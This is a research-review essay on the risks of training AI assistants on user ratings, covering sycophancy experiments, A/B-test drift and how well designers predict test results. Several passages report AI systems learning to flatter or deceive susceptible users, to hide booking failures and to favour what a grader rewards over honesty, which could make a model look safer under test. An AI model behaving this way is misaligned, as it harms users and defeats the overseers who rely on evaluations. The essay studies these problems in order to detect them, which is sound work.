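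Being rare should protect a group if its members are hard to recognise. Suppose harmful encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by as much as it lowers anyone else's. Training then favours encouragement only when the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. If half of all users are susceptible, any clue that a user is one of them is enough, but if only 2% are, the clue must be more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among others. A written note about gullibility easily meets this threshold, and a single ambiguous message probably doesn't. An assistant that remembers months of conversations has far more clues.

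### Why the remedies failed

The researchers first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This hardly reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests, where lower scores are better, according to the conference version of the paper (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025).

| Version of the assistant | Sycophancy when answering questions | Sycophancy when giving feedback | Toxic language |
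|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, safety examples added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

A developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that the version trained with 2% susceptible users was as safe as the original and that the version trained with safety examples was much safer. The tests contained none of the clues that triggered the harmful behaviour. Adding susceptible users' profiles to the test questions would probably expose more of it, but only for the kinds of users the designers think to include.

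The second remedy was to have GPT‑4o-mini read each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them. When a booking for a film festival failed, the assistant warned the user that reading subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

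The filter failed for two reasons. In the booking and advice settings, it missed subtle steering, even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still became harmful by learning from borderline ones. If users consistently rate a slightly more indulgent answer above a slightly less indulgent one, training can push the assistant beyond any example it has seen, even after the filter removes the worst examples.

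Reading the assistant's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers asked it to reason before answering, it usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

### How far simulated users limit the conclusion

The researchers gave different prompts to the models that played susceptible users and those that played the rest. They therefore assumed that some users approve of harmful advice, and tested what an assistant learns if that is true. Other features of the experiment also favoured harm. The booking tool failed every time, and in the advice setting, users who took the risk enjoyed it. Except in tests of remedies, the assistant trained only on approval, whereas Meta combined hearts with scores for helpfulness and safety. The simulation shows that targeting can arise, but not how often it would in a commercial product.

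The best evidence about real users comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used Clio to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. That is a much smaller share than the 2% in the simulation, though the simulation's figure is a share of users rather than conversations.

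In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a thumbs-up more often than average. This supports the assumption that some people approve of answers that may harm them. The researchers also found users who regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me", though these users had not necessarily given a thumbs-up.

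But the study compares different conversations rather than different answers to the same person, so people who bring personal troubles to Claude may just give thumbs-ups more readily. The study also doesn't show that training on approval caused the risky answers, or that Claude singled out vulnerable users. Sharma and colleagues did use invented prompts to test one possible way training could lead to risky answers. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the riskier answer, so a developer could not rely on it to discourage them.

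No published experiment has repeatedly retrained an assistant on real users' approval to see whether it learns to target some of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues considered this too costly and ethically difficult. They pointed instead to a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human approval made models better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right. The stakes in that study were lower, and the people judging were annotators, about whom a model usually knows nothing, whereas users may reveal a great deal about themselves.

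### Why an average hides the harm

Suppose 70% of responses win approval, both from the 2% of users who are susceptible and from everyone else. A new version treats the 98% as before, but its harmful validation raises approval among the 2% to 95%. The overall rate becomes

$$0.98 \times 0.70 + 0.02 \times 0.95 = 0.705$$

The harm shows up as an improvement of half a percentage point. If 20,000 users each rate one response from each version, chance typically shifts the difference between versions by about the same amount, so the developer would probably see no change or a slight gain.

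Breaking the results down by group helps reveal harm when the harmed users are unhappy. If approval rises to 71% among 98% of users and falls to 40% among the other 2%, the average still rises, to 70.4%, but the breakdown shows that the new version serves the smaller group badly. When the harmed users are pleased, the breakdown shows that their approval has risen by 25 points, which a developer might mistake for the update's greatest success.

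Such a jump is still a reason to read those users' conversations, much as Nie and colleagues at Meta treat an unusually high predicted win rate as a warning. But to recognise the harm, the developer needs a measure other than approval, such as expert review of the advice or a later check on how the users are doing.

The developer also has to know which users to group together. Its records may include users' age and country, but they don't include how susceptible each user is to flattery. Inferring this would intrude on users' privacy and create the kind of note that the simulated assistant learned to exploit.

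Small groups are also hard to measure. A group of one user in a thousand would supply only 20 of the 20,000 ratings for each version. Even a rise from 14 approvals to 19 could be due to chance, which would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about 9% of the time. A developer who checked 200 such groups would find many false alarms.

### Can A/B tests select for retention?

Approval can shape an assistant even if nobody trains on it. If a company launches only the updates that do well on retention in A/B tests, its assistant may gradually pick up whatever habits bring people back, including flattery and teasers. Suppose 20 proposed updates happen to make the assistant more flattering and 20 make it less so. If flattery has no effect on retention, about half of each kind will pass the test, and the effects will cancel out. If flattery raises retention slightly, perhaps 12 of the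 more flattering updates will pass and only 8 of the less flattering ones, so the assistant will become more flattering although no one intended it.

The argument assumes that updates have unplanned effects on such behaviour, as the April 2025 update of ChatGPT clearly did. It also assumes that the behaviour raises retention during the test. Users of that version were more likely to return daily, but this is only suggestive because flattery was not the only thing that had changed.

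Small effects are also hard to detect. If half of users return, a test needs about 39,000 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point, and about 3.9 million to detect a tenth of a point. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but most products don't. A smaller test would still favour flattering updates slightly, because random error is as likely to help an update as to hurt it. The product would just drift towards flattery more slowly.

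The assumption that retention decides which updates launch is only partly true. Meta's AI characters team used live engagement tests to judge each version. OpenAI looks at several measures, and it has also acted against the trend by withdrawing the April update and training GPT‑5 to flatter less. Developers can undo this kind of selection if they measure the behaviour and are willing to lose some retention.

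A/B tests also exert weak pressure compared with direct training. A decision to launch or reject an update is a single yes or no, while a reward model can learn from millions of ratings. Picking the best of several candidates, as OpenAI did in April 2025, exerts more pressure than accepting or rejecting one. A/B tests alone are therefore more likely to cause slow drift than the targeted manipulation in the simulation. A developer could look for drift by giving the same conversations to every past version and counting the teasers, needless follow-up questions and uncorrected mistakes.

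### Learning what the grader wants

In the simulation, the assistant learned what particular users would reward. Training might also teach a model a more general habit of working out what the grader, the process that scores its answers, will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this habit in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training.

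Such a habit is hard to detect, because the answer that pleases the grader is usually also the one that helps the user. The researchers therefore trained one copy of each version on invented documents which said that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and a second copy on documents which said the reverse. If the first copy used the first style 80% of the time and the second used it 30% of the time, the gap of 50 percentage points would measure how far the model favoured the grader's preference over users'. In other pairs of copies, OpenAI's leadership took the place of users.

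The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

The researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

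| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was more honest than the other version when it had learned that honesty would score well, and much less honest when it had learned that honesty would score badly. It could therefore look better than it was in a safety test if it recognised that it was being tested.

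The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. The public never used these versions, and the run was meant to improve the model's abilities, not to please users. The evidence therefore supports only part of the worry about user approval, namely that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to whatever it believes will score well. Højmark and colleagues designed their method to work with other beliefs too, so a developer could apply it to an assistant trained on thumbs ratings. One copy would be taught that raters reward agreement while users want to hear about their mistakes, and the other would be taught the reverse.

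## Randomized experiments: do users rate most highly what helps them most?

Training an assistant on users' approval is safest when people approve of what helps them. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to different versions of an assistant, then comparing their ratings with a separate measure of what they wrote, learned or decided. Users can overlook a benefit, rate inaccurate answers highly or rate harmful answers highly, and evidence of one of these problems is not evidence of the others.

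### Better briefs, lower ratings

The best evidence that ratings can miss a benefit comes from Microsoft Research. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) tested whether people write better with AI if they have to plan first. Each of 297 workers wrote two briefs with help from GPT‑5.3, one on whether a city should give its staff a four-day week and one on how a client should introduce hybrid working.

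For the first brief, about half the participants had extra planning panels. After they typed a request, the panels showed questions about what the brief should convey, who would read it and what it should achieve, followed by choices of analysis, structure and points to cover. The AI wrote a draft only after these steps. The other participants used an ordinary chat window beside an editable document. For the second brief, everyone used the ordinary version.

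The researchers removed the formatting from all 594 briefs, and GPT‑5.4 then graded them on seven criteria, each from 1 to 4. The planning group averaged 0.09 points higher on the first brief and 0.07 higher on the second, which are small effects. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random brief from the planning group would score higher than a random one from the other group about 58% of the time on the first task and 56% on the second.

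People who rated 107 of the briefs found a much larger advantage, of 0.44 and 0.43 points. They saw the original formatting, and the planning group had used more headings, so layout may explain part of the difference. But the biggest gap in their ratings was in how feasible the proposals were, which headings alone would not improve.

The planning group also wrote better prompts for the second brief. Their prompts scored 14.4 out of 39 for stating clear goals and dividing up the work, compared with 11.1 for the others. Even so, 40% of all participants pasted in only the task description, which scored zero.

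About three days later, the researchers asked participants what each brief had been about. Among the 159 who replied, 65% of the planning group and 46% of the others could name the topic of the first brief, and 54% and 38% could name the topic of the second. With so few replies, the 19-point gap for the first brief could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 34 points. Naming a topic is also weak evidence that someone understood or remembered the argument.

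Despite these benefits, the planning group rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. They also reported a heavier mental load on the first brief, but there was no reliable difference on the second.

Kewenig and colleagues did not preregister their hypotheses and analyses. This matters most for the results for recall and for the quality of the second brief, which only just reached statistical significance and might not have under a different reasonable analysis. The drop in helpfulness ratings is much clearer.

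### Was the low rating a mistake?

The planning group averaged 27.84 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16.35 for the others. Someone who takes 70% longer to write a slightly better brief may reasonably call the tool less helpful.

The experiment gave participants little reason to value the improvement. They earned £20 an hour, so the extra 11.5 minutes were worth about £3.80. The best five briefs earned a £20 bonus. Even if there were five winners for each topic, an average brief had less than a 2% chance of winning, worth about 34 pence. To pay for the extra time, planning would have had to make winning about twelve times as likely. In a real job, a more feasible proposal could be worth far more than that.

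The question was also about the AI's helpfulness, not the quality of the brief. The panels made people do more of the thinking themselves, so they could accurately report that the AI had done less for them.

But participants gave this rating before the second brief, where the extra effort began to help. On that brief, the planning group did slightly better in almost the same time, 10.8 minutes compared with 10.6. If the benefit lasted for ten more briefs, the extra time spent at the start would average little more than a minute for each. The study tested only one more brief, in the same session, so nobody knows whether the benefit would last.

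The low ratings are therefore good evidence that the panels were a burden, but they do little to show that planning was useless. A designer could look for a less demanding way to get the same benefit, such as a short fixed checklist, which the experiment did not test. Some participants said the problem was having to specify everything at the start, and the researchers suggest asking the questions gradually during drafting.

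### Accuracy and approval

An assistant can also lose approval by disagreeing with people. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT‑5.4-mini four personas. The baseline had no special instructions. The objective persona put accuracy before agreement but had to remain respectful. The mildly sycophantic persona was supportive and criticized gently, while the strongly sycophantic one agreed with users even when that made its answers less accurate.

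The researchers first tested the personas without human participants. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with a single persona and rated it. Another 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from a persona at least twice, and revised them. A language model graded the emails from 0 to 5.

| Persona | Correct answers under pressure | Correct answers without pressure (different test) | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective | Improvement in email score |
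|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 53.0% | – | – | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 54.3% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 53.6% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 53.6% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

The personas knew about the same amount, but differed greatly in how easily a user could talk them out of a correct answer. The difference depends on how hard the user pushes. In two tests with lighter pressure, the strongly sycophantic persona wrongly changed its answer only 10% and 15% of the time, compared with 3% and 4% for the objective persona. All these tests favour stubborn personas, because the user's objections are always wrong.

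Participants rated the objective persona as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, on five-point scales. They were discussing whether to ban single-use plastics, make a four-day week standard and moderate social media more strictly. These questions have no known correct answer, and nobody measured how accurate the personas were, so the ratings do not show that participants rewarded inaccuracy.

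The email study did not show that the objective persona was more useful, either. Its users added more words, but after adjusting for first-draft quality, their final emails scored just 0.03 points higher than those of baseline users (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18). Since the average improvement was only 0.30 points, the study could have missed a worthwhile benefit. Writing to complain about the wrong headphones or noisy neighbours may also be too easy for better feedback to matter much.

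Making the assistant more sycophantic did not raise its ratings above the baseline, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that developers have little to gain from adding flattery. But the baseline already sided with the user 72% of the time in one test of opinions, when a neutral assistant would do so 50% of the time. The baseline's average satisfaction rating of 4.41 out of 5 also left little room for improvement, and with about 50 people per persona, the study could not have detected a small gain.

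In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence on accuracy, because they compared ratings with what happened to the same people. They trained two copies of Llama 3 8B to advise shoppers, using a language model to play the customers. The simulated customers judged one copy immediately after each conversation, and judged the other only after learning whether their purchase met their needs. Immediate feedback taught models to mislead, for example by claiming that a television had 8K resolution when it did not.

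The researchers then had 200 real people shop with one copy or the other. Participants had a requirement to meet but could see the products' features only by asking the assistant. They rated the assistant immediately after deciding, and again after buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
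| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

In their first ratings, people failed to penalize the misleading assistant rather than actively rewarding it. Kongsilp's simulated customers also did not mark an assistant down for false reassurance, but these raters were real people. The purchases were imaginary and the model was small, so the experiment does not show how often a current assistant would mislead shoppers.

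### Advice that people liked

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether sycophantic AI harms people's judgement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, reports three preregistered experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either supported the poster or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight turns. The table shows how participants who received support differed from the rest, on seven-point scales.

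| Measure | Imagined conflict, 804 people | Imagined conflict, 801 people | Real conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the response's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants preferred the advice that made them less willing to apologize or change. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received support apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

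The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm because outside readers had agreed on who was wrong. In the real conflicts, the assistant had only the user's account. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in the study's preprint that they told one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the users who became surer of themselves may have had good reason to.

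This design also does not show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from condemnation. The researchers considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as support.

In a later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but the result suggests that condemnation may account for part of the effect they found.

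Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal decisions, and the researchers chose decisions where uncritical support could do harm. Users of the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than users of the neutral one. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with others.

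That difference is small, and the researchers had classed the measure in advance as exploratory. But a rating after each conversation would miss this kind of downside, because a user can accurately report that a chat was comforting without knowing that it will make the next talk with a friend feel disappointing.

Knowing more about the source of a reply does not necessarily protect people from its influence. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated a reply higher if they thought a person had written it, but it influenced their judgement about equally either way. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a dispute with a sycophantic chatbot, and some were warned that it was sycophantic. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them. A developer could therefore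 change an assistant's ratings without changing its effect on users.

### How the gaps in ratings compare

The table expresses each gap in ratings as a share of the rating scale's full range. The comparison is rough because the studies asked different questions, and the size of a gap does not show how much the difference matters in practice.

| Experiment | Version with higher ratings | Rating gap | Outcome for its users |
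|---|---|---|---|
| Kewenig and colleagues, helpfulness | Ordinary chat | 9% | Slightly worse briefs and poorer recall, but 11.5 minutes saved |
| Naveed and Fain, satisfaction | Baseline instead of objective persona | 16% | No detectable difference in emails written by a separate group |
| Liang and colleagues, first rating | Almost equal | 1% | Much more regret with the version trained on immediate feedback |
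| Cheng and colleagues, quality in the live chat | Supportive assistant | 8% | More certain of being right, less willing to repair the relationship |

The largest gap in ratings came with no detectable difference in outcome, while there was a large difference in outcome where the ratings gap was close to zero. Developers therefore cannot correct ratings by a fixed amount and need to measure an outcome that suits the task.

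### Which later measures could help

For some tasks, an outcome could replace the immediate rating. After delivery, a shopping assistant can ask whether the product met the customer's needs, or it can count returns. Participants in the experiment by Liang and colleagues learned the outcome within the same session, but a real shop would have to wait for delivery.

Assessors who do not know which version of the assistant someone used can grade written work straight away. To find out whether a feature taught users anything, a developer has to remove it and give users another task, as Kewenig and colleagues did.

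A later test without AI answers can show whether people still depend on the assistant. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 adults practised checking health claims, some of them with AI. After a median of eight days, 474 of them (86%) returned to judge 16 new claims without an AI answer. This return rate leaves less room for bias than in the recall survey by Kewenig and colleagues, to which only about half replied.

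Personal advice is harder to assess because a friendship, for example, depends on much more than one conversation with an assistant. A developer could ask users a month later whether they had apologized, whether they regretted following the advice, and how the relationship was going. The answers would be weak evidence about any single response, but across many users they could show which version of an assistant served people better.

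Such a comparison needs roughly 390 answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the drop in social satisfaction, about 0.2 standard deviations. If half of users reply, that requires inviting about 780 per version. The developer of a widely used assistant could easily do this before a major launch.

The delay makes these measures less suitable for frequent training updates like Cursor's. Instead, a developer could use occasional follow-ups to learn which immediate ratings to distrust. If planning tools repeatedly got poor ratings at first and good ones a month later, the developer would give less weight to a poor first rating for the next one.

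Asking users something more precise than which assistant they prefer can also help, without any delay. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but not more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

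Liang and colleagues propose simulating the delay by having a language model predict what would happen after the user acted on the advice. The rater sees this prediction before judging the conversation. The prediction does not depend on the assistant's claims, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. This method suits shopping advice, where the outcome depends on checkable facts such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Predicting how a friend will respond to an apology would be much harder. Developers would still need to follow up with some real users to check the predictions.

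## How well designers and experts predict the effects of a change

If users' ratings can mislead, a developer could rely more on its designers, but this helps only if designers can predict which changes will work. Much of the evidence on whether they can comes from websites, which companies have been improving through A/B tests for many years.

### Microsoft's record

*Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) reports that only about a third of the ideas that the company's teams A/B tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. About a third made no significant difference, and a third made it worse. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) puts the share of positive results at only 10% to 20% for Google and for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft's *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* links Bing's low rate to how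 well optimized it already was.

Teams may test mainly the ideas they are unsure about, which would make designers look worse at prediction than they are. But Kohavi and colleagues note that Amazon commonly tested every new feature, and fewer than half succeeded there too.

Designers' judgement may still have some value at these rates. At Microsoft, about as many ideas helped as hurt. A random change to a well-tuned product would usually make it worse, so achieving even that rate probably takes some skill.

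Kohavi and colleagues asked more than 200 people to guess the outcomes of eight A/B tests, choosing each time between a win for A, a win for B and no significant difference. They averaged 2.3 correct answers, below the 2.7 expected from random guessing. The quiz was meant to convince people that they predict badly, so it may have favoured surprising results. In another contest, a company that had drawn new designs for a property search box asked people to pick the best of six versions. Only 3 of 21 chose the winner, which raised revenue by almost 10%.

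Staff sometimes misjudge the value of an idea. In 2012, a Bing employee suggested a new way to display the headlines of advertisements. It needed only a few days' work, but managers gave it low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer decided to test it. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States, without hurting the main measures of user experience. Staff had also overvalued a plan to show Facebook and Twitter content beside Bing's results. It cost more than $25 million and hardly changed engagement or revenue.

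The headline idea came from an employee, though, not from the A/B test. The mistake was ranking it below hundreds of others. Designers with a low success rate can still improve a product steadily if they test their ideas. Suppose that of ten ideas, three would each raise a metric by 1%, three would each lower it by 1% and four would do nothing. Launching all ten would leave the metric about where it started, while testing them and keeping only the three good ones would raise it by about 3%.

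### Predicting a metric and predicting benefit

All these figures measure how well people predict a metric the company has chosen, and a metric can rise when users are worse off. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that made Bing show very poor search results to some users. Searches per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements.

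Bing wanted a larger share of all searches, so the number of searches had seemed a natural measure of success. Kohavi and colleagues broke it into parts:

$$\text{searches per month} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{searches}}{\text{session}}$$

Suppose 1,000 users each visit a search engine ten times a month and search twice per visit, for a total of 20,000 searches. If poor results force them to search 2.2 times per visit, the total rises to 22,000. If they later visit only eight times a month, the total falls to 17,600, but a short test would end before that drop. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommended aiming for more visits per user and fewer searches per visit, provided that people still found what they wanted.

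A designer who expected the bug to lower revenue would have mispredicted the metric, despite correctly judging that the bug was bad for users. Some of the failures in Microsoft's record may be like this, but there is no way to tell how many. For an AI assistant, sessions per user would be as ambiguous as retention.

### What experts expected from sycophantic advice

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compares experts' predictions with the results of an experiment on people's decisions. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to invest some money, or how much tax someone owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

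The researchers compared the average choices of two groups of people who initially leaned in opposite directions. If a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already lean, the gap between the groups should grow.

| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups' choices, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

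The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, yet it narrowed the gap by about a fifth. The more sycophantic one left it almost unchanged.

A group of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields predicted the results before seeing them. About 85% correctly expected the ordinary chatbot to be sycophantic. But 82% expected it to widen the gap, and only 10% predicted a narrowing at least as large as the actual one. Most of those who expected any narrowing seem to have had the wrong reason, because they thought more sycophancy would backfire and narrow the gap further. Senior researchers did no better than junior ones.

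The experts may have given sycophancy too much weight because the survey asked about it before asking about decisions. They seem to have overlooked that a sycophantic chatbot also provides information. More than a third of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning, and on questions with a correct answer, people who had talked to it made smaller errors. Users may also correct for flattery, for example by subtracting two points from a chatbot's ratings if they expect it to rate every plan two points too high. Consistent with this, the gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly.

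The result does not show that sycophancy is harmless. Most of the 30 decisions had no correct answer, so moving away from an initial leaning was not necessarily an improvement. Conlon and Schwardmann also accept that sycophancy may do more to confirm people's views in areas closer to their identity, and cite Cheng and colleagues' study of personal conflicts.

### Whether users want more sycophancy

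Participants slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, though that difference could be due to chance.

Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic assistants, but the studies made different comparisons, so their findings don't necessarily contradict this one. The sycophantic assistant in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the alternative was much less supportive. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary level of sycophancy with a higher one.

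Together, the studies suggest that people like about as much support as current assistants give and would miss it if it were removed, but gain little from more. Naveed and Fain's results fit this pattern, since their participants trusted the objective persona less than the baseline (3.73 compared with 4.26 out of 5), and making the assistant more sycophantic than the baseline did not raise satisfaction.

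The subject matter also differed. Someone working out a tax bill wants the right answer, while someone describing a quarrel may want sympathy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more eager to consult a chatbot on questions with a correct answer than on moral ones. Developers therefore can't assume that what users like in one kind of conversation is what they will like in another.

### Predictions about AI products

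Experts have also misjudged how much an AI tool would help. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the programmers believed that it had sped them up.

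The programmers were much better at predicting how long each task would take. Their forecasts for tasks with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. They seem to have learned from experience which tasks are hard, but not how to predict what a new tool will change.

The trial provides little evidence about today's tools. METR (2026), the research group that ran it, began a new experiment in August 2025 but considers the data unreliable, largely because more programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI.

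For AI assistants, the most direct evidence concerns users' reactions to single responses. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Chinese technology company Tencent, built a test called *UXBench* from the logs of a popular Chinese assistant. It contains 1,000 responses that got a good reaction from users and 1,000 that got a bad one. Three people with years of experience in customer service judged 50 responses each, and 26 language models judged all 2,000. The researchers also trained their own model on about 17,000 other examples of users' explicit feedback.

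| Who predicted the reaction | Correct overall | Bad reactions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Three human experts | 66%, 68% and 74% | 72–76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 26 models | 75.3% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V3, the worst | 55.6% | 11.6% |
| Model trained on users' feedback | 77.2% | 72.4% |

Guessing would score 50%. Each expert's score is based on only 50 responses, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which is too large to show whether the best models predict better than people. All 26 models were too optimistic, and the humans recognised more of the bad reactions than the best model did. However, these experts had not designed the assistant. The researchers had also removed unclear cases, so predicting reactions in ordinary use is probably harder.

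When Hong and colleagues told five of the models to work out who the user was and what they wanted before judging, accuracy rose by 4.5 points on average. Telling them to reason step by step did not help consistently.

Experts may also judge by different standards from ordinary people. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) reanalysed ratings of 1,600 summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. An LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's scores did. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the disagreement. A developer who tests an LLM judge only against experts could wrongly conclude that it predicts what users like.

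### Agreement among experts

Agreement can make a design team more confident even when it comes from shared assumptions. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) reports that 15 experts agreed fairly well with one another about which web pages would win A/B tests (kappa 0.53), but their agreement with the real results was no better than chance (kappa about zero). Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells predictions of website tests.

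If 0.53 is taken as the correlation between any two experts, the number of independent opinions among the 15 is

$$\frac{15}{1 + 14 \times 0.53} \approx 1.8$$

A sixteenth expert with the same training would add almost nothing, while a tester with a different background, or a few real users, would probably add more.

Squoosh has since done much better with a model trained on records of how people browse. In *Squoosh Bench*, Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues (2026) had the model simulate 1,000 shoppers for each version of a web page. It correctly classified 84% of 318 past A/B tests as a win for the old page, a win for the new one or inconclusive. The most accurate general-purpose model classified 62% correctly. Always guessing the most common result would have been right at most 57% of the time.

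Persson (2026), of Spotify, also found in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* that human data improves such predictions. On a public archive of headline tests, a language model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect that the headlines had on people, so a real gain of ten clicks per thousand readers would look like a gain of about four. Adjusting the answers with data from real people corrected the underestimate. A company can therefore use models to extend what it learns from users, but it still needs their data.

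An AI assistant is more complicated than a shopping page or a headline because people can change what they ask it to do. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that, for this reason, a test on fixed prompts cannot by itself predict the result of a live A/B test. Suppose a new model raises the success rate from 90% to 92% on routine tasks and from 40% to 60% on difficult ones. Users of the old model bring it difficult tasks 20% of the time, so it succeeds 80% of the time overall. If users trust the new model enough to bring it difficult tasks half the time, it succeeds only 76% of the time and looks worse in the A/B test, even though it is better at both kinds of task. The prediction also depends on which prompts are tested. OpenAI's challenging prompts predicted the direction of large changes only 54% of the time.

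### Noticing faults and deciding on principle

Besides predicting metrics, designers can notice kinds of faults that the company does not yet measure. When a bug in Bing raised revenue by 30%, people could tell from the search results that something was wrong. A member of OpenAI's Model Behavior team objected to the flattering version of ChatGPT before the company had a launch test for sycophancy.

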